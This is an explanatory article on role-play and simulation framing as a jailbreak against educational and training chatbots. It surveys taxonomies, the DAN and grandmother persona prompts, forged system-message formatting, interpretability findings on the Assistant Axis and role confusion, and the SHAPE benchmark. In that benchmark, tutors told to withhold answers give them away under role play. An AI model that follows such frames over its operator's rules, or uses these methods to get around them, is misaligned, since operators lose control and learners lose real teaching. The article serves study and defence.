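# Role-play and simulation framing as a jailbreak technique in educational, training and consulting chatbots

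## What role-play and simulation framing is, and where chatbots meet it

Role-play and simulation framing is a way of getting a chatbot to produce something that its makers told it to withhold. The user presents the request as a part to act, a past event to reconstruct or a make-believe exercise, and the chatbot answers within that scenario. Suppose a school's maths chatbot has instructions to guide pupils without giving them solutions. A pupil asks for x in 4x − 7 = 21 and gets a hint about adding 7 to both sides. The pupil then asks the chatbot to play a classmate reading out her finished work on the same equation. In character, the chatbot replies that x is 7, although its instructions have not changed. *SHAPE* (2026), a benchmark for educational chatbots, tests real models with role play as one of its two main "pedagogical jailbreaks".

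### The terms

Deutschlandfunk, the German public broadcaster, traces the word "jailbreak" to computers and phones, especially Apple's, whose owners removed the manufacturer's restrictions. For chatbots, a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its developer or operator has prohibited. The developer is the company that trains the model, and the operator is the organisation that builds a chatbot on that model and sets its instructions, such as a school publisher or a hospital's training department.

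Developers set limits mainly through safety training, which teaches the model to refuse certain requests or limit its answers to them. They may also add a classifier, a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and can block them. Operators set their limits in a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before the user's messages. The tutor's rule against giving solutions would go there.

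Some researchers use "jailbreak" more narrowly. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on applications built on language models, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) reserve the word for attacks on the model's safety training. They use "prompt injection" for hostile text that overrides the instructions of an application or its user, and note that the two overlap. By their definitions, the pupil has broken the application's rules but has not jailbroken the model. The wider sense suits education better because most of what a tutor must withhold is restricted only by the operator, and a pupil testing a rule does not know whether it comes from the application or the model's safety training.

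A frame is the role, story, time period or simulated setting that surrounds a request. A persona is the character or profession a model is told to speak as. If a chatbot is told to play a classmate reading out her homework, the classmate is the persona and the scene is the frame.

### Kinds of frame, and who sets them

In an expert role, the model answers as a chemist, a barrister or a senior teacher, on the assumption that such a person would speak freely. In a historical reconstruction, the user asks how people did something in a given period or what someone living then would have said about it. In a simulation or game, the model plays a patient, an angry customer or an opponent in an exercise with its own rules. Real prompts mix these framings. For example, a nursing exercise set on a hospital ward in 1918 combines a profession, a period and a simulation.

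It also matters whether the model or the human takes the role. Damianakis and Psounis classify telling a chatbot to be a doctor separately from telling it that the user is a doctor. Giving the chatbot the role changes the situation in which it answers. A user who claims the role gives the chatbot a reason to comply, and the chatbot usually has no way to check the claim.

The frame can come from the operator, from the user, or from an attacker posing as someone else, and its source affects how much weight it deserves. Damianakis and Psounis summarise the AI companies' own documents as a ladder of authority. The developer's hard rules stand at the top. Below them come the provider's system prompt, the operator's instructions and then the user's messages. Web pages, uploaded files and other text that the model reads along the way have no authority at all. (The companies differ on details, and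 the ladder is not a standard.)

A language school that tells its chatbot to play a Parisian waiter is setting up a role-play as the operator, and the model should stay in character. A student who asks for a mock oral exam is setting one up as the user, which is fine as long as it doesn't override the operator's rules. An attacker claims authority that belongs to somebody else, for instance by formatting a message to look like part of the system prompt, or by planting a persona in a document that the chatbot will read. Damianakis and Psounis give a persona under a forged system heading two labels, one for the pretence and one for the forgery.

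### Where published taxonomies put it

In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) sorted jailbreaks into seven families, one of which covers impersonation and fictional scenarios. This family includes role play, where the model acts as a particular individual; fictional framing, which uses jokes and stories; and benign context framing, which presents the request as research or a controlled experiment and includes games as a special case. The researchers had 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian model, for two hours each, and labelled the resulting 1,364 conversations by hand. The impersonation family appeared in 696 of them (51%), more than any other family. Role play was the most common technique in combined attacks, with 331 uses, and in 240 of those the model had to pretend to be a different AI.

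Damianakis and Psounis classify attacks by which part of the text changes while the request stays the same. One of their six classes, "scenario framing", covers personas, simulations, fiction and hypotheticals, and games. Historical reconstruction is not listed separately, but a change of time frame is enough to put a prompt in this class. They classify a claimed real-world purpose as social engineering. A request presented as academic research therefore counts as social engineering in their scheme but as framing in another, so anyone comparing how common "role play" is across papers has to check what each paper includes in the term.

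The counts also differ. Scenario framing appears in 13.6% of the 4,663 attack templates that Damianakis and Psounis labelled from thirteen benchmarks, and in only 4% of a sample of 4,000 from a contest against a defended email assistant. Their corpus consists of prompt injections and leaves out dedicated jailbreak benchmarks, so these figures do not contradict the 51% from Rome. Students with a chat window and two hours often used pretending, while people trying to get past an email assistant's filters mostly used forged and disguised text. Users of a teaching chatbot are probably more like the students.

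Other schemes classify jailbreaks differently. Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Anyone Can Jailbreak*, distinguish fictional role-play from expert impersonation because research on impersonation had developed separately. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) sorts attacks into four families, eight categories and seventeen mechanisms, and files each attack only under its dominant mechanism. This simplifies counting but works poorly for prompts that combine methods. Giarrusso and colleagues gave most of their conversations several labels, and the median benchmark template in Damianakis and Psounis's set spans two classes.

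### Why teaching, training and advice are exposed

An operator could forbid a banking chatbot to play characters and lose very little, but a language tutor may need to play a shopkeeper, and a clinical simulator has to play a patient. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that role-play jailbreaks draw on a model's ability to adopt assigned roles, which developers train some models to have. A blanket ban on role-play would therefore cause over-refusal, the rejection of legitimate requests because they resemble prohibited ones, and would block the requests these products exist to serve. The chatbots instead have to judge what a character may say, and a rule for that is much harder to write than a ban on characters.

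Frames also vary in what they unlock. Some content, such as working instructions for a weapon, is just as dangerous coming from a tutor as from a general assistant. Other content is off limits only in one product. The solution to 4x − 7 = 21 is harmless, and *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) concedes that a determined student can always retype the problem elsewhere, so its stated aim is only to make the guarded route the easiest one to take.

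A tutor still has a reason to withhold answers. *SafeTutors* (2026) defines a tutor's safety by whether it promotes real learning, and counts help that spares the learner the thinking as a failure. Giving away a solution the tutor was told to withhold is usually called answer leakage. *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (2026) extends the idea to revealing a decisive calculation, or giving a hint so narrow that the learner has no key step left to work out. It also explains that ordinary content moderation fits the problem badly because what must be withheld changes with each exercise, depends on the learner's progress, and may become permissible to reveal later in the same conversation.

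The two sorts of content are not always easy to separate. A clinical training tool may need to discuss drug doses that a public wellness chatbot should avoid. In the homework case, safety training gives a model little reason to refuse algebra, so the operator's instruction may be the only barrier. A frame that gets around that instruction is therefore weak evidence of whether the same frame would extract something dangerous.

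### The persona prompts of 2023

The best-known examples date from 2023. Users passed around "Do Anything Now", or DAN, a prompt that told ChatGPT to act as an AI without rules. Others asked the chatbot to speak as a fondly remembered grandmother whose bedtime tales contained the forbidden information. Mustafa and colleagues cite an early study that gathered 1,405 jailbreak prompts from sites such as Reddit and Discord. Role-play was among the common themes, and success rates reached up to 95% on the models of the time. They report that by July 2025 most recent models refused outright when they tried expert impersonation, but fictional role-play still worked despite significant fixes. The journalist Eva Wolfangel told Deutschlandfunk that the excuse of writing a novel hardly works any more. In the Rome exercise, however, DAN prompts succeeded in 7 of 22 conversations with a model of seven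 billion parameters. Prompts that leading models refuse can therefore still work on the small models a school might run to save money.

### How to read an attack success rate

Most of the evidence on frames consists of attack success rates. An attack success rate is the share of adversarial prompts that obtain the prohibited content, as scored by a stated judge. The judge may be a person or a list of refusal phrases, but it is often a language model that scores other models' replies, called a judge model. Measuring what a frame adds also requires a baseline, which is the result for the same requests without the frame.

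In a hypothetical test, a researcher puts 100 prohibited requests to a chatbot inside a role-play frame, and 60 succeed. If 55 of the same requests succeed when asked plainly, the frame has added five points. That gap is well within chance for samples of this size, since the standard error of the difference is about seven points, treating the two sets of replies as independent. The researcher has learned that the chatbot answers most of these requests anyway, but very little about role-play. If only 5 had succeeded without the frame, the same 60% would be strong evidence that the frame matters.

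Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, put 50 harmful requests to three small open models, once as written and once inside a published science-fiction frame. A judge model scored one reply to each prompt.

| Model | Plain request | Science-fiction frame | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 0% | 30% | 30 points |
| Vicuna-7B | 24% | 32% | 8 points |
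| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 50% | 50 points |

Llama 2 and Vicuna look equally vulnerable to the story if you read only the framed column, but Vicuna was already answering a quarter of the requests without it. The models are small, two of them are old, and Nguyen and colleagues ran the full experiment only once, so the table is more useful for showing how to read such results than for measuring current chatbots.

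The Rome exercise provides a rougher comparison. Conversations using techniques from the impersonation family succeeded 15.1% of the time, compared with 6.4% for conversations using no technique. The direction of the difference is plausible, but students chose their own wording and methods, so the two groups did not contain the same requests, and the lower figure is based on seven successes.

A high baseline can also mean that the test questions were poor. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a large comparison of jailbreaks in which between 31% and 52% of the supposedly harmful requests succeeded unaltered, depending on the model. Many of them, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps, broke no reasonable policy.

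The number of attempts should match as well, because a study that gives the role-play version of a request many tries and the plain version only one is partly measuring the effect of repeated attempts. If each try has a probability p of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a 1% chance per try grows to about 60% over 90 tries. When Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 each plain request 100 times, the share of requests with at least one success rose from 0% to 50% without any role-play frame.

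The measured success rate also depends on how replies are judged. Nguyen and colleagues used three judges to score replies to the science-fiction frame across all three models. A check for missing refusal phrases counted 66% as successes, the judge model counted 37%, and a small model trained on human preferences counted none. The gap was wider for requests translated into rarely used languages, where the phrase check counted 96.0% as successes and the judge model 2.7%. In one batch of 50 such replies, 31 only translated the request back into English.

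Tests of tutoring chatbots use a different criterion for a successful attack. In *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (2026), one model plays a student trying to extract the solution, another plays the tutor, and judge models mark each turn for whether the answer has leaked. Success there means that a student got the solution to, for example, an algebra problem, so the success rate is not comparable with one for extracting weapons instructions.

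## Why a role or a scenario changes what a model refuses

Developers train models to refuse. In *Jailbroken*, the first systematic explanation of jailbreaks, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two ways in which this safety training can fail, and researchers still use their terms.

### Conflicting goals and gaps in training

Wei and colleagues call one of these failures competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse certain requests. These goals are usually compatible, but a prompt can make them conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction. Role-play does this almost by definition, because an instruction to stay in character is harmless in itself and training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions. Once the character has started speaking, a sudden apology from a chatbot is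 also an unlikely next line, because the stories and scripts in the training text rarely continue that way.

The other failure is mismatched generalisation. Models learn their general abilities from far more text than developers use for safety training, so they can handle requests in settings that safety training did not cover. Wei and colleagues demonstrated this with requests in a machine encoding that GPT-4 could read. An invented world or a distant period could be another such setting. Refusals can also fail when someone rewords a request in the past tense, which suggests that even ordinary phrasing can fall outside what safety training covers.

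They tested these ideas in spring 2023 on 32 requests taken from red-teaming, in which developers attack their own models to find weaknesses. GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests when asked plainly. The strongest of four popular role-play prompts raised that to 75%, and raised the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 3% to 97%. Another persona never worked on GPT-4 as a user's message but worked 53% of the time as a system prompt. The percentages are rough with only 32 requests, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. It suggests that a persona influences the model more when it comes from the operator's position.

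Some direct evidence also suggests that instructions alone can make a model less likely to refuse. One of the prompts had no character, only rules about how to word the reply, and it succeeded with 25% of requests on GPT-4. When Wei and colleagues reversed the rules, it succeeded with none.

By contrast, three of the four role-play prompts never worked on Claude v1.3, Anthropic's model at the time, and the fourth worked 9% of the time. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. The training seems to have taught it to refuse the role-play framing itself, because it also refused a harmless test request inside these prompts. Other methods still worked, and at least one attack succeeded for each of the 32 requests.

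A weakness of these two explanations is that together they can account for almost any result. One can attribute a successful role-play prompt to competing objectives or an unfamiliar setting, and a failed one to the developer having trained against it. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) classifies claims of an educational purpose as competing objectives, but they could arguably count as unfamiliar settings too. Wei and colleagues acknowledged this weakness. They could not look inside GPT-4 or Claude, and described their evidence as indirect confirmation. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still presented the two failures as a hypothesis and the underlying causes as poorly understood.

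Wei and colleagues also predicted that bigger models would not solve the problem. The training objective of InstructGPT, which they describe as the basis for GPT-4, rewards the model for staying close to its original text predictions even while it learns to refuse, so the trade-off is part of the objective. Developers have since blocked many of the 2023 personas, which shows that training can strengthen refusals against frames they know about, though fictional role-play has kept working for longer.

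### The chatbot as a character

A different explanation starts from what a model does before safety training. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each possible next word. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as this predictor placed inside a script. A hidden preamble introduces a helpful assistant talking to a user, and the model supplies a plausible next line for that character.

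The preamble describing the chatbot's role is short, and as the conversation grows, the user's messages can extend or overwrite that description. The role changes with them, so users can lead a chatbot into a role its designers never intended, sometimes without meaning to.

Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to illustrate how loosely a model is committed to a role. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, then asks it to reveal the answer. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. Those answers narrowed the set of possible objects without fixing on one. In their view, the character a model plays is likewise a range of possibilities that each new line narrows or shifts.

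Their account is verbal, but it translates into a simple formula:

P(refusal | text) = Σ P(character | text) × P(refusal | character, text)

The model's chance of refusing is an average over the characters who might be speaking, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose, for illustration, that there are only two possible characters, an assistant who refuses a certain request 98% of the time and a fictional smuggler who refuses it 10% of the time. If the text so far makes the assistant 95% likely to be the speaker, the chance of refusal is about 94%. If a role-play prompt lowers the assistant's likelihood to 30%, the chance of refusal falls to about 36%, even though each character would refuse as often as before.

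That example assumes that refusal belongs to the assistant character. Shanahan and colleagues don't claim this; they are describing the model before developers train it to refuse. The assumption is somewhat plausible, since novels contain many characters who would explain how to pick a lock and very few who would refuse because of a policy. But safety training might instead tie refusal to certain topics, whoever is speaking, in which case changing the character would make little difference. Finding out which is true requires measurements inside a model.

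### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the assistant character inside three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). At each layer of its network, a model turns every piece of text into a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where some directions correspond to recognisable traits.

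Lu and colleagues had each model play 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost. Five system prompts per role and 240 questions gave 1,200 replies for each. A judge model discarded the replies that did not take on the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest. They did the same for the model answering as its ordinary self. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the averages:

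v = mean(ordinary assistant) − mean(fully played roles)

Subtracting any two averages gives a direction, so it matters that a second method found much the same one. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, and it did so here without using any information about which replies came from the assistant. Its leading direction closely resembled v in the middle layer of all three models, with a similarity above 0.71, where 1 means identical. The three models also ordered the roles along this leading direction in nearly the same way.

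In this order, consultants, reviewers and evaluators sit near the assistant's end, as does the tutor in Llama. Bards, ghosts and tricksters are at the far end. An instruction to act as a tutor therefore probably moves a model very little away from the assistant's end, which counts against the idea that any role loosens its restrictions.

The axis also seems to predate safety training. Lu and colleagues pushed two base models, which had not yet been trained to act as chatbots, towards the assistant end of the axis. The models then produced more text in the voice of helpful professionals such as therapists and consultants. This fits Shanahan and colleagues' view that the assistant draws on characters already in the training text.

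To test how the axis relates to refusal, Lu and colleagues used 1,100 persona jailbreaks from an existing collection covering 44 kinds of harm. These prompts produced harmful replies 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of question without a persona. The personas, such as violent extremists, were chosen because they seemed likely to comply, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary roles such as a shopkeeper.

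Pushing the activations towards the assistant's end while a persona was in place reduced harmful replies. Refusals rose only slightly, because the model usually still engaged with the question but steered it towards something harmless. Pushing the activations away from that end slightly increased harmful replies.

A further experiment suggests that distance from the assistant only partly explains harmful replies. The researchers opened conversations with a role and an innocuous question, then asked something harmful. The further the first reply was from the assistant's end of the axis, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Replies near the assistant's end were very rarely harmful. Squaring the correlations shows that position on the axis accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The particular character explains some of the rest. Angels and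 demons are about equally far from the assistant, but demons gave more harmful replies.

Models also drift along the axis without an attack. In simulated conversations, they stayed close to the assistant when the topic was coding or writing, but moved away when users disclosed emotional distress or pressed the model about its own consciousness. A model's position seemed to depend more on the latest message than on its earlier position. In one conversation, Qwen began by playing a broker who dealt in inside information and answered several unethical requests. After a run of ordinary how-to questions, its activations drifted back towards the assistant, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. The effect of a persona can therefore fade, and a test that asks one question straight after the role-play prompt may overstate how long it lasts.

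### Holding a model near the assistant

Lu and colleagues used the axis to build a restraint, which they call activation capping. At chosen layers it applies this rule to each activation h:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, ⟨h, v⟩ is how far h lies along it, and τ is a threshold. If the threshold is 10 and the activation lies at 4, the difference is −6, so the rule adds 6 units of v to bring the activation up to 10. An activation at 13 is already past the threshold, so the rule doesn't change it. Despite its name, the rule sets a floor that stops the model from moving too far from the assistant, and it leaves everything else about the activation unchanged.

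The researchers set the threshold so that a quarter of 912,000 replies fell below it. This is also close to the average for ordinary assistant replies. They applied the rule to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

Harmful replies to persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%. Performance held up on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings improved it slightly. With a 60% reduction, a persona prompt that used to work 80% of the time would still work about a third of the time. Lu and colleagues chose the settings using these same tests, so the rule may do somewhat less well on new ones.

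It is unclear whether a capped model can still play a role well enough for a simulator. A clinical exercise needs a convincing patient, but none of the four tests measures how convincingly a model stays in a role. The broker conversation is somewhat encouraging, because Qwen still took the part with capping on while redirecting or refusing the unethical requests, but it is only one conversation. Capping also requires access to a model's internals, which an operator who rents a closed model doesn't have.

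Lu and colleagues list other limits. They tested three mid-sized models without step-by-step reasoning before the answer, so the leading commercial models may not have the same geometry. The assistant character may also have aspects that a single straight line cannot capture.

### Who is speaking

Some frames depend on a false claim about where a message comes from. A model receives the operator's instructions, the user's messages and any web pages as one stream of text. Software adds tags to mark the source of each part, and the order of authority among the sources depends on the model following those tags. Researchers also call these sources "roles", meaning the operator, the user or a web tool rather than a character.

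In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) investigated whether models rely on the tags. They put the same neutral web passages inside each kind of tag and trained a simple classifier to tell from the models' activations which tag surrounded the text. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could only learn the effect of the tags.

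The classifier also responded to style in real conversations. In one chat about gardening, it gave the model's private reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with all the tags removed and 85% with the whole conversation relabelled as coming from the user. Across four models, text written in the style of a user scored between 76% and 88% as user text even when its tags marked it as coming from a web tool. The models evidently infer who is speaking largely from the style of the text.

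This affects what a model refuses. Ye and colleagues added text imitating a more trusted source to harmful requests, and the success rate across six models rose from 0–4% to about 60%. When they rewrote the same arguments in a plainer style, it fell to 10%. They also ran 1,000 trials with commands planted in web pages. The commands that the classifier rated least like user text succeeded 2% of the time, and those it rated most like user text succeeded 70% of the time. Even a plain statement about who was speaking could shift the rating.

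Ye and colleagues found that text reads less like a system prompt to a model the further it is from the start, and that adding more system tags doesn't help. They offer this as an explanation for why long system prompts become less effective. *The Illusion of Role Separation* similarly reports that fine-tuned models often use closeness to the beginning as a shortcut for recognising the operator's text. If a school puts its rule against giving solutions at the end of a ten-page prompt, the model may give the rule less weight than the school expects.

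It is harder to establish whether role confusion causes the attacks to succeed. Mogford, in *role confusion sounding like the cause is indistinguishable*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, reproduced the direction of the main results on one of the same models, with 16 harmful questions. Mogford then changed the model's internal reading of the source while leaving the text alone. Small changes barely affected the model's behaviour. Large changes reduced the attack's success, but random changes of the same size reduced it just as much. The classifier's reading could therefore accompany the attack's success without causing it, which Mogford compares to a thermometer registering a fever.

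A co-author replied in the comments that the classifier was meant only as a measuring tool. The causal argument depends on the web-page trials, which kept the command fixed and varied only the label around it. Any other factor that could explain the link would have to respond to real tags, respond to false labels and affect obedience, which would make it hard to distinguish from the perceived source itself. That argument is reasonable for the web-page trials, but the co-author conceded that the writing-style experiment is less clear-cut because a rewrite changes many things at once.

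Despite its name, role confusion explains attacks that forge the operator's voice better than it explains role-play. When a pupil asks a maths tutor to play a classmate, the request openly comes from the user. Ye and colleagues likewise limit their claim to attacks that impersonate a more privileged source. Their classifier experiments cover models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. In a later write-up, they note that the leading closed models now mostly resist the imitation attack, but they suspect that these models have learned to distrust their own reasoning and still cannot tell sources apart.

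### Does the model "believe" the scenario is unreal?

A popular explanation for these effects is that the model thinks the scenario is pretend and so sees no harm in answering. Some research comes close to saying this. Giarrusso and colleagues, for example, describe benign context framing as making a request appear less risky. Shanahan and colleagues would object to the word "thinks" because, on their account, a chatbot has no literal beliefs, only characters who appear to have them. The claim can be reworded more carefully to say that the model represents the request as fiction, which lowers its internal signal of harm.

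Two other explanations predict the same behaviour. The frame might make signs of harm harder to detect by surrounding them with innocent text, whether or not that text is fictional. Or the model might detect the harm as strongly as ever but comply anyway, because its tendency to follow instructions has become stronger or its tendency to refuse has become weaker.

A model's replies alone can't show which explanation is right, but its activations can help. If the harm signal drops when the frame is added, that supports either the fiction or the burial explanation. If the signal stays high but the model stops refusing, the fault lies somewhere between recognising harm and acting on it. Telling fiction apart from burial would take another experiment, with two prompts that differ only in whether they present the scenario as real.

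Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, showed that a model's internal signal that a request is harmful can be present without the signal to refuse it. They examined three small open models at the end of the user's request and again at the end of the closing tags that follow it, just before the reply begins. Harmful requests that the model went on to answer looked like other harmful requests at the first point but like harmless ones at the second. Removing the closing tags cut Llama 3 8B's refusals of harmful requests from 96% to 58.9%, which suggests that much of the decision to refuse forms in those last few tokens. They also found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal without fully reversing the harm signal. *HARC* (2026) reports that harm and refusal lie along separate directions in certain layers, and that this structure recurs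 across five model families.

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* applies this approach to role-play itself. Its researchers paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, then put both through four role-play frames. For each pair they measured the difference in activations between the harmful and harmless versions. Writing r for that difference without the frame and δ for the difference with it, the score is

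⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖²

A score near 1 means the original distinction is as strong as before, and a score near 0 means little of it remains. When role-play overturned a refusal, the distinction stayed strong at the request but weakened at the start of the reply. It was also weaker there than in cases where the model kept refusing. When the researchers added the lost difference back into the activations, refusals returned. This is evidence that the weakened distinction helps cause the model to comply, at least in the models they tested.

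The study also split the frames into persona, scenario and closing instructions, and tested every combination. A part that had little effect alone could have a considerable effect when combined with the others. An operator who tests a persona without its scenario may therefore miss their combined effect.

These results count against burial, and against any version of the fiction explanation in which the harm signal weakens. They don't quite rule out the possibility that a model represents a request as both harmful and fictional, and complies because it is fictional. *The Safety Relay* comes closer to testing this by comparing acting out a scenario with analysing it, but the scenario is equally fictional in both cases.

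Evidence from outside the laboratory models also suggests that compliance explains the effect of role-play. *The Safety Relay* cites role-play experiments by Qin and colleagues (2026) in which models produced harmful answers even though their written reasoning acknowledged the risk. *SHAPE* provides a clearer example from maths tutoring, where Gemini 2.5 Pro withheld solutions from unprepared students 99% of the time under ordinary questioning and 4% of the time under role-play. These requests carried hardly any harm signal for role-play to weaken, and a fictional setting doesn't change the answer to an equation. The simplest explanation is that the user's instruction to play along outweighed the operator's instruction to withhold solutions.

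There is better evidence that a role or scenario strengthens a model's tendency to comply, or weakens the link between recognising harm and refusing, than that it makes the model treat the situation as unreal. Most of the evidence about models' internals comes from small open models, and the largest commercial ones may work differently.

### Whether the answers are any good

A model that stops refusing doesn't necessarily give a useful answer. Souly and colleagues (2024) built StrongREJECT, a benchmark that scores both whether a model refuses and how useful its jailbroken reply is. They reported that jailbreaks which get past safety training also tend to make a model less capable, so studies counting only refusals had overstated the danger.

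The loss in quality probably depends on the kind of jailbreak. Wei and colleagues didn't grade the replies for quality, though they remark that jailbroken answers often looked informative and accurate. They did record how often a reply was too garbled or off-topic to classify. On GPT-4, this happened for 62% of requests in a simple letter-substitution cipher, but for no more than 6% with any of the four role-play prompts. The likely reason is that the model uses some of its ability to decode the cipher, while role-play prompts are written in ordinary language. An answer in character can still be wrong even if it is fluent and on topic.

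The loss of quality offers little protection in tutoring. *SHAPE* reports that its prompts drew correct final answers with high probability, which is all that a pupil copying homework needs. Lower quality doesn't protect people seeking health advice either, since a worried person may act on a confident reply from a pretend doctor with no way of knowing that the role has made it worse.

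## Maths tutors told to withhold answers

A maths tutor may have to withhold a solution from one student and give it to another. *SHAPE*, published in April 2026, sets an explicit rule for this decision and measures how often chatbots break it under role play.

### When a tutor may give the answer

The researchers built a graph of 211 concepts in linear algebra, the branch of maths that deals with vectors and matrices. An arrow from one concept to another means that students need the first before they can learn the second. For each question, the researchers identified the concepts that its solution uses, then followed the arrows backwards to find everything those concepts depend on. If Req(q) is the full set of concepts needed for question q, and s is the set that the student has mastered, the tutor may give a direct answer only when

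Req(q) ⊆ s

The tutor may give the answer only if the student has mastered every concept the question requires. For example, projecting one vector onto another requires the dot product, the length of a vector and projection itself, so a student who hasn't learned the dot product should get a question about that instead of the answer. The tutor should teach only concepts that the question requires and the student hasn't mastered, including at least one that the student is ready to learn.

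The benchmark uses 1,786 problems from an existing collection. The researchers kept those that a small model, Llama 8B, solved between 20% and 80% of the time, which removed trivial and very hard ones. Each "student" is a list of mastered and missing concepts, and nobody has a conversation with them. The researchers listed every combination of concepts for each problem, then discarded those in which a student knows an advanced concept but not its prerequisite. A problem with three concepts has eight combinations, but only four are possible if each concept builds on the one before. This left 9,087 of 12,238 student-question pairs.

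Each model gets three scores. Safety is the share of unprepared students from whom the tutor withholds the answer. Helpfulness is the share of fully prepared students to whom it gives a solution. Pedagogy is the share of safe replies that ask about a concept the student is missing.

### What role play did to the rule

Every model received a system prompt that listed what the student did and didn't know, and prohibited direct answers to students with gaps in their knowledge. The researchers then sent each question in three ways: alone as a baseline, with a refusal-suppression prompt, and with a role-play prompt. Both attacks came from the user. Refusal suppression restricts the form of the reply so that the model can't refuse or ask guiding questions.

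| Model | Safety: plain question | Safety: refusal suppression | Safety: role play | Helpfulness: plain question | Helpfulness: role play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.21% | 90.26% | 74.35% | 100.00% | 99.44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.86% | 91.69% | 66.27% | 38.55% | 74.86% |
| GPT-5 mini | 94.77% | 93.11% | 36.10% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93.82% | 31.59% | 24.23% | 99.44% | 100.00% |
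| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 100.00% | 78.62% | 12.35% | 17.88% | 100.00% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.05% | 16.86% | 4.28% | 98.32% | 99.44% |
| Qwen3-80B | 99.29% | 0.00% | 0.24% | 1.12% | 100.00% |
| EduChat-8B | 21.77% | 12.93% | 27.89% | 84.91% | 71.70% |

Out of 100 unprepared students, Claude Opus 4.5 gives the answer to about 6 when they ask plainly and about 76 when they use the role-play prompt. GPT-5 does much better, but its number still rises from 9 to 26. (Another table in the paper puts GPT-5's starting safety at 100%, which would make its drop 26 points instead of 17.)

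The researchers drew 200 of the 9,087 pairs at random, repeated the test three times and averaged the results. That is enough to establish drops of this size, but the main experiment used only one role-play prompt, so it doesn't show how much the result would change with a different one.

That prompt gave the model a persona that only outputs answers, but it also placed the model in a simulated evaluation with penalties for explaining, imitated the formatting of a system message, and had the user claim to be a maths teacher who already knew the material. The results don't separate the effects of these parts. The claim to be a teacher is a particular problem, because *SHAPE*'s rule allows direct answers to people who have mastered the concepts. A model that relied on the user's claim over the system prompt could have given the answer while still following the rule.

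In a further test, where students merely pretended to have mastered the prerequisites, safety stayed at 94% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 98% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It fell from 94% to 74% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 6% under role play. A false claim of mastery therefore explains little of the effect of role play for most of these models. However, the models may give more weight to a teacher's claim than to a student's.

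Role play reduced safety more than refusal suppression did on all eight closed commercial models. Refusal suppression barely affected GPT-5 mini, but role play made it give away most of its answers. The researchers also tried four other kinds of attack on five models. Encoding the request, which exploits gaps in safety training, hardly worked. Emotional pressure reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's safety to 39%, and a different set of restrictions on the reply reduced Claude Opus 4.5's to 6%, lower than under role play. Role play was the most reliable attack across models, but it wasn't the strongest against every model.

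In the role-play condition, 96% to 98% of the answers that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 gave prepared students were correct. For Qwen3-80B the figure was 57%, so a pupil who copied its answers would often have handed in a wrong one.

These figures are for general models given a tutoring prompt. The researchers couldn't access ChatGPT's Study Mode or Google's LearnLM through an API, so they adapted LearnLM's published instructions and a prompt that supposedly approximates Study Mode. The commercial products may have other protections.

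### Why helpfulness can rise under attack

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave solutions to only 18% of prepared students when they asked plainly, but to all of them when they used role play. The attack made it more helpful to these students only because the model went from refusing almost everyone to answering almost everyone, whether or not they were prepared.

Subtracting the share of unprepared students who get the answer from the share of prepared students who get it shows how well a tutor distinguishes the two groups. A tutor that follows the rule perfectly scores 100 points, and one that ignores what the student knows scores about zero. Under role play, Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 97 points to 4, and GPT-5 dropped from 91 to 74. Qwen3-80B had the largest safety drop in the benchmark, 99 points, but it scored less than one point on this measure both with and without role play, so it was never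 telling the two groups apart.

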